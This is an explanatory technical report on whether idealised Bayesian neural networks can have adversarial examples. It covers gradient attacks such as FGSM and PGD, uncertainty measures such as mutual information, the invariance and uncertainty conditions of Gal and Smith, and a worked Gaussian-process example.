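# Can an ideal Bayesian neural network have adversarial examples? The sufficient conditions and how close real models come

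## Adversarial examples, Bayesian neural networks and two kinds of uncertainty

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model err. Usually it is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, with a change too small for a person to notice. Neural-network image classifiers are easy to fool this way and often give the wrong answer with high confidence. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, so its prediction is an average over many networks. The prediction is uncertain where those networks give different answers. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Yarin Gal and Lewis Smith (2018) proved that an idealised BNN cannot be made to give a wrong answer with high confidence if it shares the invariances of its data and its uncertainty rises fast enough away from its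 training data. Researchers have since disputed how close real networks come to that ideal.

### How an attack works

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect and named it. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They could solve this optimisation problem only approximately, but for every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They took randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and altered them until it labelled each one "ostrich".

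Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

The best-known illustration is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" (reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). Theorists are still working on why this happens, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from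 Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the same example.

Any claim about robustness needs a limit on how much the attacker may change the image, because an attacker who can redraw the whole image can change its label. This limit, measured in a stated norm, is the perturbation budget ρ. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ρ. Under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes may not exceed ρ. Most papers write ε for the budget, but Gal and Smith use ε for a confidence threshold, so this report uses ρ.

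Goodfellow and his co-authors made their panda with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ρ · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x, y))

Here w stands for the network's weights, y for the true label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. This takes one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses at every step.

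Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why one crude step can be enough. Suppose a unit computes the weighted sum w·x over n pixels, and the weights have average magnitude m. Moving each pixel by ρ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ρmn. The limit on each pixel's change stays fixed as images get larger, but the total effect grows with n, so 100,000 tiny changes can add up to a large one. They argued that common types of network are close enough to linear for the same to happen. With ρ = 0.25 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

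Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and corrects course as it goes:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(w, xₜ, y)) )

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes a step of size α smaller than ρ, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and steps again. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π brings it back inside. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Π just clips each pixel to within ρ of its original value.

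Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. For several test images they ran it from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. They also trained networks on PGD examples in place of the original images, a method known as adversarial training, which amounts to minimising the worst loss within the budget:

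minimise over w the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w, x + δ, y)

Their best networks kept a robust accuracy (the share of attacked inputs that still receive the correct label) of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Such figures are upper estimates, because a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed.

### From a prior to an averaged prediction

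Ordinary training searches for one good setting of the weights. The Bayesian approach keeps every setting and weighs each by how well it accounts for the data. It begins with a prior p(w), a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, commonly a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training set D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

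p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To classify a new input x, one averages the predictions of all the networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The average is over probabilities. If one network gives 0.98 for "dog" and another, with equal weight, gives 0.02, the BNN's prediction is 0.5.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. The denominator p(D) is an integral of p(D | w) p(w) over every possible setting of the weights, and Sommer and Rügamer (2026) explain in *Position* that it has too many dimensions to compute. A crude grid with ten values per weight would need 10^1,000,000 evaluations for a network with a million weights. There is no formula for the integral either, because a network's output is a complicated nonlinear function of its weights. The posterior also has many separate peaks, so a good description of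 the region around one peak can miss most of the rest.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids computing the denominator because it needs only the product p(D | w) p(w) and its gradient. The algorithm simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose shape comes from that product, and records the particle's position at intervals. Each recorded position is one complete set of weights, and in the long run the positions are distributed as the true posterior. HMC takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample could take as much computation as tens of thousands of passes over the training set. They used HMC to measure how far less demanding methods depart from the true posterior, and found that those methods gave distinctly different predictions.

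Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. One picks a simple family of distributions q(w), for example an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts q to maximise

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior p(w). Maximising the expression brings q as close to the posterior as the chosen family allows. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report that the usual variational fits settle around one peak of the posterior and so understate the uncertainty.

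Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step. Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times, and treat the varying outputs as if they came from posterior samples. This is variational inference where q is the distribution produced by applying random on–off masks to one fixed set of weights. It also tends to capture only one peak of the posterior.

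A fourth route goes to the opposite extreme and makes the network infinitely wide. When a BNN has one hidden layer and suitably scaled Gaussian priors, its distribution over functions converges to a Gaussian process (GP) as the layer grows without limit. Under a GP, the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs. Researchers can therefore derive by hand how uncertain the model is at a given distance from its data, which is why GPs recur in the theory. Classification still needs some approximation, because the labels make the posterior non-Gaussian.

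Sampling has become much faster since 2021. Sommer and Rügamer report that, given a good starting point, drawing the samples now takes about as long as ordinary training, where it used to take ten or a hundred times longer. They cite a convolutional network with 73 million parameters. They also list adequate exploration of the posterior among the field's unsolved problems. The faster samplers generally skip a correction step that exact methods include, so the BNNs that can be run in practice are still approximations.

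An attack on a BNN has to aim at the average. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, give the appropriate form of FGSM as

x′ = x + ρ · sign(∇ₓ L(E_w[p(y | x, w)], y))

The attacker first averages the predictions over the sampled weights and then takes the gradient of the loss. Some papers instead compute a gradient for each sampled network and average the gradients. This attack is weaker under the usual losses, so it can make a model look more robust than it is.

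### Measuring what the model does not know

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, such as a handwritten mark halfway between a 1 and a 7, and more training data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the input is unlike anything in the training set, so the data barely constrain the network's prediction. More data would reduce this kind. Epistemic uncertainty is more useful for detecting attacks, because ambiguous digits are common in ordinary use.

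With two classes, the entropy of a prediction p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is zero bits when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 0.5. The predictive entropy of a BNN is h applied to the averaged prediction, and it measures total uncertainty. To isolate the epistemic part, one subtracts the entropy that the individual networks have on average:

I = h(average of p) − average of h(p)

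This is the mutual information between the weights and the label, or how much we expect learning the true label to reveal about the weights. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used it in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* to choose which data to label next. They interpret it as identifying inputs where the model as a whole is unsure but individual settings of the weights are confident, which can only happen if the settings disagree.

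Suppose half the sampled networks give class 1 a probability of 0 and the other half give it a probability of 1. The average is 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit and all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Now suppose every network gives class 1 a probability of 0.5. The average and the predictive entropy are the same as before, but each network's own prediction now has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The averaged prediction alone is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart.

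The average entropy of the individual networks is at least zero and at most the entropy of their averaged prediction, so the mutual information lies between zero and the predictive entropy. Smith and Gal (2018) pointed out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that an attacker who drives the averaged prediction towards a confident wrong answer lowers the predictive entropy, and with it the upper limit on the mutual information. At an averaged prediction of 0.99, the predictive entropy is 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is at most 0.08 bits. A successful attack of this kind therefore removes the high mutual information that would have exposed it. Conversely, the averaged prediction cannot be confident where mutual information is high, which helps the defender.

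Gillis and Trappenberg call the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either, depending on the class of models chosen. They also report the objection that mutual information stays low when the networks disagree but each is unsure. If half the networks give one of two labels a probability of 0.3 and the other half give it 0.7, they favour different labels, yet the mutual information is only about 0.12 bits.

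### Two definitions of being fooled

Smith and Gal observed that there is no precise definition of an adversarial example. Most researchers, including Feng and colleagues, use what may be called the label-change definition, which counts an input x′ as adversarial if it lies within the budget ρ of a natural input x and the model gives it the wrong label, regardless of the model's confidence.

Gal and Smith used a narrower notion in one respect and a wider one in another. They set a threshold ε and call a binary prediction confident if its probability for class 1 is above 1 − ε or below ε. They suggest ε = 0.1. An adversarial example is then one of the following:

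- an input far from the training data that the model nevertheless classifies with confidence, such as a "garbage" image that looks like nothing at all
- an input x + η, where η is a small perturbation, for which the model gives a confident answer that differs from its confident answer on x

A cat-or-dog classifier might give "dog" a probability of 0.97 for a photograph of a dog. If an attacker alters the photograph within the budget and lowers that probability to 0.40, the label changes to "cat", so the altered photograph is an adversarial example under the label-change definition. It is not one under the confident-error definition, because 0.40 counts as "don't know". Even if the attacker lowered the probability of "dog" to 0.12, giving "cat" 0.88, the altered photograph would still not be an adversarial example under the confident-error definition with ε = 0.1.

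The 2014 paper that introduced FGSM contains a real case of this kind. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. The network mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues described RBF networks as naturally immune to adversarial examples, in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled.

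Conversely, garbage images count as failures under the confident-error definition, but the label-change definition doesn't apply to them because there is no natural image to start from and no true label to change. When Goodfellow and his co-authors fed 10,000 images of pure random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, it assigned a probability above 0.5 to some digit for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%.

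The right definition depends on what happens after the model answers "don't know". In a clinic that passes doubtful scans to a doctor, an uncertain answer causes some delay but little harm. Feng and colleagues formalise this as selective prediction, in which the system rejects any input whose uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. If no one is available to take over, or if the attacker wants the system to refuse legitimate inputs, an attack that makes the model uncertain has succeeded. A guarantee against confident errors does not by itself ensure any minimum robust accuracy at a given ρ. It is also worthless on its own, since a classifier that returns 0.5 for every input satisfies it. Gal and Smith therefore also care about coverage, the share of valid inputs on which the model gives a confident answer.

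### Why averaging looked promising

Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrangements, often described as a surface of much lower dimension and called the data manifold. Smith and Gal worked from the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off this manifold, where training has not constrained the network's output. A single network may still give a very confident answer there. The networks in a posterior all fit the training data, but training does not force them to agree away from it. Their average prediction should therefore drift towards 0.5, and the mutual information should rise. To succeed, an attacker would need one perturbation that misleads most of the posterior in the same direction.

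Early evidence gave this thin support at best. In a 2017 survey, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated nearly all the published methods for detecting adversarial examples. Smith and Gal cite a detector based on dropout uncertainty as the partial exception, but Feng and colleagues, citing the same survey, count it among the broken ones. Although their own results weigh against the idea, Feng and colleagues grant that there were good reasons to expect more robustness from a model that can represent the limits of what it has learned.

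Older evidence also suggested that averaging alone does little to protect against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST from different random seeds and attacked their averaged prediction. The error rate was 91.1%, no better than for a single network. When they aimed the attack at only one of the twelve, the ensemble still got 87.9% wrong. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, averaged three networks with different architectures and evolved unrecognisable images against the average. The images reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of 1,000 classes. Szegedy and colleagues had noticed from the start that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one trained on different images.

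A full posterior might contain more variety than twelve networks trained in the same way, which are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of the weights that fit the data. But attacks transfer between networks, which suggests that networks that fit the same data may also extrapolate in the same way. If they do, averaging more of them will not produce the missing uncertainty. The networks in the posterior need to disagree at the points an attacker can reach, and whether they do depends on the architecture and the prior. Gal and Smith's theorem assumes this disagreement, and also assumes that the model shares the invariances of its data.

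## The first condition: the model shares the invariances of the data

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the camera moves slightly to the left. In their Definition 2, Gal and Smith collect all such harmless changes into a set 𝒯. A transformation T belongs to 𝒯 if, for every training input x and every label y,

p(y | x) = p(y | T(x))

Here p is the data distribution, so the equation concerns the true labels, not any model's predictions. For images, 𝒯 might include small shifts and slight deformations.

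The proof then uses an enlarged training set, which contains T(x) for every training input x and every T in 𝒯, each with the label of the original x. This set may be infinite, but it is used only in the proof. The network is trained on the original finite set.

Under Definition 3, a network is "idealised" if, on every point in the enlarged training set, it gives class 1 a probability of exactly 1 when the label is 1 and exactly 0 when the label is 0. A Bayesian idealised network is an average over such networks, so it gives the same probabilities on those points. Since x and T(x) get the same output, the model shares the invariances of the data, at least on the enlarged set.

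These definitions work only if the data is unambiguous. No network could fit a training set in which the same image appears once with label 0 and once with label 1, so Gal and Smith assume that no training input has both labels. Strictly, the definitions require the stronger assumption that every valid input has one certain label, which Gal and Smith state in an appendix. Suppose instead that the true probability of class 1 is 0.9 for two different training images, and by chance one has label 1 and the other label 0. Swapping the two images is a transformation in 𝒯, so the enlarged set contains each of them with both labels. Gal and Smith think that a proof using mutual information in place of predictive entropy could do without the assumption.

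### Coverage

A look-up table shows why the theorem needs this condition. The table stores the training images and returns the stored label for any exact match and "don't know" for everything else. No attacker can make it confidently wrong, but it is useless because a new photograph never matches a stored one pixel for pixel. A network that became uncertain immediately outside its training points would be useless for the same reason.

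Invariance is meant to extend coverage to valid inputs that are missing from the training data. If a translation-invariant network is confident about one photograph, it is equally confident about every shifted copy. For full coverage, the transformations in 𝒯 must be able to produce every valid input from some training input. If the data have an invariance that the model lacks, the model may reject valid inputs. As long as the second condition holds, this reduces coverage but does not cause confident errors.

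### Two concentric spheres

Gal and Smith illustrate the condition on an artificial dataset whose invariances are known exactly. The dataset comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to identify which sphere it lies on.

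Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point after each step to keep it on its sphere. The altered point therefore keeps its true label, and it is as typical of the data as any other point because the data are spread evenly over each sphere. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Adversarial examples can therefore lie on the data manifold, contrary to the hypothesis that Smith and Gal worked from.

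Gilmer and colleagues also proved a link between the error rate and the distance to the nearest error. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The bound holds for every model, whatever its architecture. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall to about two in a million.

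Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, for any choice of poles. Errors are farthest from typical points when they form a single cap around one pole. But even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so most points are close to an error.

A simpler model shows how a network can be this accurate and still be easy to attack. Gilmer and colleagues trained a "quadratic network", whose decision boundary is

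α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. A typical point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too high offset others that are too low. An attacker can move the point towards the directions with the worst coefficients.

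Rotation invariance removes this freedom. A rotation-invariant quadratic network treats all directions alike, so it has a single coefficient α. A training point on the inner sphere requires α < 1, and one on the outer sphere requires 1.69α > 1, or α > 0.59. Any α that fits these two points classifies both spheres perfectly.

The same holds for any rotation-invariant model, because its output depends only on the distance from the centre. If it gives the right answer at one point on a sphere, it does so on the whole sphere. In the terms of Definition 2, rotations carry one training point to every other point on its sphere, so the enlarged version of a two-point training set contains all possible data. The two points do not determine the model's output at other radii. An ordinary rotation-invariant network might be very confident about a point at radius 5, and only the second condition rules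 that out.

The link between error rate and distance is much looser on real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but is on average 6.59 away from a digit. Their convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, and its nearest errors were on average 1.3 away. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows a model to be more robust without having a lower test error.

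### Applying the condition to photographs

For photographs, nobody can list the transformations in 𝒯. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, objected that it is unclear how to check Gal and Smith's conditions in practice, since that would mean verifying that the network is invariant under every symmetry of the data. Gal and Smith concede that these transformations are very difficult to define for real data. They are hard to define even for handwritten digits, because a small rotation leaves a 6 as a 6 but enough small rotations turn it into a 9. Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026), in *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, had to leave out the 9s to make a version of MNIST with true rotational symmetry.

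A deeper problem is that Definition 2 allows too many transformations. It does not require T to be simple or continuous, or to do the same kind of thing to every image. For example, a map that sends one cat photograph from the training set to any other cat photograph in the world, and leaves all other images alone, satisfies the equation and so belongs to 𝒯. One cat photograph and one dog photograph are then enough to generate every unambiguous photograph of either animal, and an idealised network labels all of them correctly with probability 1. Read literally, the first condition comes close to assuming perfect generalisation. The theorem is still valid, but it does not explain how a network trained on finitely many photographs could meet this condition.

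Gal and Smith also define 𝒯 more narrowly, as the transformations one can extract from the model's architecture. This definition is easier to check, but the invariances built into image networks are mostly shifts, and shifting a photograph of one cat can't produce a photograph of another. Under the narrow definition, the enlarged training set therefore leaves out most valid photographs, which have to be covered in some other way.

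Ordinary networks also cannot output exactly 0 or 1. A binary classifier usually converts its final score z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is 0.99995 at z = 10, but no finite score gives exactly 0 or 1. A BNN with a Gaussian prior also leaves some posterior probability on networks that fit the training data badly, so it is not an average of idealised networks. This gap is easier to repair, because with ε = 0.1 it is enough for the averaged prediction at a training point to be above 0.9 or below 0.1. Continuity then keeps the predictions at sufficiently close points on the same side of the threshold.

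Gal and Smith address the problem of listing transformations with an argument from test error. Suppose a model has zero error over the whole data distribution, and every valid input has one certain label. The model then gives the true label y at almost every x. A transformation T in 𝒯 does not change the true label, so the model also gives y at T(x). It is therefore invariant to T almost everywhere, even if nobody has written T down. As evidence that real models come close to this, they report that a dropout network classified more than 99% of MNIST test digits correctly.

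"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions that have zero probability under the data distribution, and an attacker can search for them. The argument also assumes that T does not send many inputs into the exceptional set. Rotations of the spheres satisfy this assumption, but Definition 2 allows arbitrary maps, which may not. No finite test can establish that the error is zero. Test error averages over the data distribution, so it reveals very little about rare inputs. The spheres network made no errors on 20 million test inputs but still had errors close to typical points.

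The reply works better as a defence of coverage, which the condition is meant to ensure. Researchers can measure coverage without knowing any of the invariances, by counting how many ordinary test images receive a confident answer. Accuracy alone doesn't establish coverage, since a correct answer may not be confident. But Gal and Smith also cite evidence that convolutional networks have low uncertainty on ordinary test images.

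### Building in a known symmetry

Even the most familiar invariances hold only roughly for photographs. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, tested an ImageNet classifier with exact invariance to cyclic shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. The classifier was much more robust than a version that kept a position signal, and so lacked exact invariance, when an attacker chose the worst cyclic shift. The gap between the two versions was much smaller for shifts that crop the image or interpolate between pixels, which are closer to what happens when a camera moves.

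Building in exact invariance can also be a mistake when the symmetry is only approximate. *The Symmetry Budget* (2026) analyses data that generically break a cyclic symmetry, and concludes that a network should assume the full symmetry when data are scarce and no symmetry once the sample passes a critical size. In the experiments of *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), networks with the wrong symmetry built in did worse than networks with none, so guessing the contents of 𝒯 is risky.

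When a symmetry is known, a Bayesian model may not need every one of its networks to have it, although Definition 3 requires this. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that the average over infinitely wide networks trained from different random starting weights is exactly invariant if the training data include every transformed copy of every image, even though the individual networks are not invariant. This holds for all inputs, including ones far from the data manifold. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to finite-width networks, provided that the architecture and the distribution of starting weights respect the symmetry.

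Both results concern an average over infinitely many networks, which a practical ensemble can only approximate. The same reasoning would apply to an exact BNN posterior if its prior had the symmetry, because transforming the input would then only swap equally probable networks. But unlike in Gal and Smith's proof, the transformed copies would have to be in the real training set.

### Invariance and robustness in trained networks

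In the theorem, invariance provides coverage, and the second condition protects against attack. Experiments also show that invariance alone is not a reliable defence and that it sometimes makes a network easier to fool.

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the simplest such case. Singla, Ge and colleagues trained networks on just two images, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. An attacker needed an ℓ2 perturbation of about 1 to change a fully connected network's label. For a shift-invariant convolutional network on images with d pixels, about 1/√d was enough, or 0.036 for an image the size of an MNIST digit.

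This happens because a linear classifier that ignores position can use only the average brightness, which a single dot hardly changes. Singla and colleagues proved that one type of infinitely wide convolutional network learns exactly this linear rule. They also found that fully connected networks were more robust than shift-invariant ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

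A shift-invariant classifier can avoid this weakness. One example compares how far the brightest pixel rises above the grey with how far the darkest falls below it. Changing its answer takes a perturbation of about 0.71, however large the image. The trained convolutional network also had the correct invariance, but it learned a fragile feature.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* for networks that are equivariant to quarter-turns, meaning that when the image turns, the network's internal features turn with it. Without adversarial training, a ten-layer equivariant network was 65% accurate on CIFAR-10 against PGD with ρ = 0.01, compared with 67% for an ordinary network with adversarial training. At ρ = 0.05 the figures were 38% and 42%, and at ρ = 0.10 the equivariant network's accuracy fell to 12%.

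These results are hard to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' theory, equivariance steadies the network's gradients along the directions in which a symmetry moves the image. But quarter-turns move the image in large, separate jumps, so an attacker limited to small changes never moves in such a direction. The benefit was also uneven. On images degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions, with ρ = 0.01, a network with both rotation- and scale-equivariant branches averaged 3% accuracy, compared with 7% for an ordinary one.

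Krumtünger and colleagues studied which invariant features a rotation-equivariant classifier relies on. The classifier, designed for quantum computers, samples each image along rings around its centre. On several datasets it relied heavily on the average brightness of each ring. That feature is perfectly invariant to rotation, but attacks designed on ordinary classifiers could easily disturb it. Removing it from the model's output made the classifier more robust with little loss of accuracy. Krumtünger and colleagues tested only these transferred attacks, so an attacker with access to the model itself might do better.

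The same classifier was also invariant to changes that should have affected its output. Krumtünger and colleagues scrambled the images in a way that preserved every rotation-invariant quantity available to the model. The images no longer looked like digits, but accuracy stayed at 84%. A model can therefore share all the invariances of its data and also have invariances that the data lack. If the classifier is also confident about the scrambled images, they are garbage examples under Gal and Smith's definition.

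A model that is invariant to T gives x′ and T(x′) the same label, so if it mislabels x′, it also mislabels T(x′). *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports a test of this on PGD images made with a budget of 16/255. When the researchers applied the random alterations used in training to these images, the network still gave them the attacker's chosen label about 95% of the time.

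## The second condition: uncertainty rises fast enough away from the data

Invariance settles which inputs the model should recognise. The second condition covers every other input, where the model should answer "don't know". In their Definition 5, Gal and Smith draw a safe ball around each point of the enlarged training set. Within it, the averaged prediction is confident and keeps that point's label. An idealised BNN is then a Bayesian idealised network whose mutual information I satisfies

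I(x′) > H(ε) at every input x′ outside all the safe balls

H(ε) is the entropy of a binary prediction with probability ε. For ε = 0.1 it is

H(0.1) = 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 ≈ 0.47 bits

A confident prediction has an entropy below 0.47 bits. Since mutual information never exceeds predictive entropy, a mutual information above 0.47 bits rules out a confident prediction.

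Gal and Smith describe this condition informally as uncertainty that increases "fast enough". As an attacker moves away from a training image, the networks in the posterior start to disagree, and at some distance the correct label may change. The disagreement has to lower the averaged probability below 0.9 before the attacker reaches that distance. The required rate therefore depends on how quickly the true function can vary.

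How soon uncertainty must rise also depends on how steep the model is. Suppose the averaged probability is 1 at a training point and changes by at most L, the Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance. It then stays above 0.9 for a distance of at least 0.1/L. A steeper model may have smaller safe balls, in which case its uncertainty has to rise closer to the training points. Gal and Smith hypothesise, without proof, that L is related to the model's uncertainty.

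### A worked example

A Gaussian process with a single observation is simple enough to calculate by hand. For a function f drawn from the GP, the probability of class 1 at an input is Φ(f), where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative function. This conversion is called a probit link. Take the squared-exponential kernel, also known as the RBF kernel:

k(r) = 9 · exp(−r²/2ℓ²)

Here r is the distance between two inputs. The prior variance is 9, so before any data arrive the value of f at any input has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The lengthscale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before their values become nearly independent. Now suppose that f is known to be exactly 3 at one training point. (Real classification data supply only labels, so this is a simplification.) The standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian gives the mean m and variance v of f at distance r:

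m = 3 · exp(−r²/2ℓ²)

v = 9 · (1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²))

Averaging Φ(f) over this Gaussian gives a probability of Φ(m/√(1 + v)). At r = ℓ, m = 1.82 and v = 5.69, so the probability is Φ(1.82/2.59) = Φ(0.70) ≈ 0.76.

The mutual information also depends on the average entropy of the individual functions. For the probit link, Houlsby and colleagues derived a close approximation to it:

average entropy ≈ C/√(v + C²) · exp(−m²/(2(v + C²))), with C² = (π ln 2)/2 ≈ 1.09

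At r = ℓ this is 0.314 bits. The predictive entropy is 0.797 bits, which leaves a mutual information of 0.483 bits. The same steps give the other rows:

| Distance r | Mean m | Variance v | Probability of class 1 | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5ℓ | 2.65 | 1.99 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 0.61ℓ | 2.49 | 2.80 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
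| ℓ | 1.82 | 5.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 2ℓ | 0.41 | 8.84 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| very far | 0 | 9 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |

The prediction is confident as long as m/√(1 + v) is above 1.28, where Φ reaches 0.9. Solving for r gives a safe radius of 0.608ℓ, so doubling the lengthscale doubles the radius. At that radius, about 7% of the functions in the posterior have changed sign and favour class 0, rising to 22% at r = ℓ.

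The lengthscale is an assumption about the world, and if it is too long, the GP can be confidently wrong. For example, if an input of the other class lies 0.3ℓ from the training point but is missing from the training data, the GP assigns a probability of 0.98 to the wrong label. A shorter lengthscale avoids this error but shrinks the safe balls, which reduces coverage.

Experiments on real data do not show a simple rule for choosing the lengthscale. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) derives guaranteed limits on how easily an attacker can turn one confident classification into the opposite one, and applies them to problems such as detecting spam and forged banknotes. For most datasets, more regularisation made the classifier more robust. With a long lengthscale, the GP responds almost linearly, so an attacker has to change more of the input. Very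 short lengthscales also made the classifier robust on the banknotes, but whether they do so on other datasets depends on where the training data lie.

The prior variance matters too. Far from the data m = 0 and v equals the prior variance, so the mutual information tends to

1 − C/√(v + C²)

This limit is 0.67 bits for a prior variance of 9 but only 0.28 bits for a prior variance of 1. With a variance of 1, Definition 5 fails even at infinite distance. A typical function then gives class 1 a probability between Φ(−1) = 0.16 and Φ(1) = 0.84, so each function's own prediction is uncertain, which keeps the mutual information low. The limit exceeds 0.47 bits only if the prior variance is above about 2.8.

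Practitioners usually fit the prior variance to the data, which doesn't guarantee that it stays above 2.8. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested a GP classifier on artificial two-dimensional data and found that the fitted variance fell as the training set grew. When they gave both classes the same distribution, the variance quickly approached zero. The GP then had almost no uncertainty about its probabilities anywhere, although those probabilities stayed close to 0.5.

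### Predictive entropy is enough

With a prior variance of 1, the GP fails Definition 5, but its prediction still tends to 0.5 far from the data, so no input there gets a confident prediction. The definition is therefore stricter than the theorem needs.

The proof uses the mutual information I only in the chain H(p) ≥ I > H(ε), where p is the averaged prediction and H(p) is its predictive entropy. Since H(p) > H(ε) is enough to conclude that p lies between ε and 1 − ε, one can state the condition in terms of predictive entropy instead.

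In the worked example, the two versions give different results over a wide band of distances. Predictive entropy passes 0.47 bits at 0.61ℓ, but mutual information does so only at about 0.97ℓ. Between those distances, the GP violates Definition 5 even though it is never confident and so cannot make a confident error.

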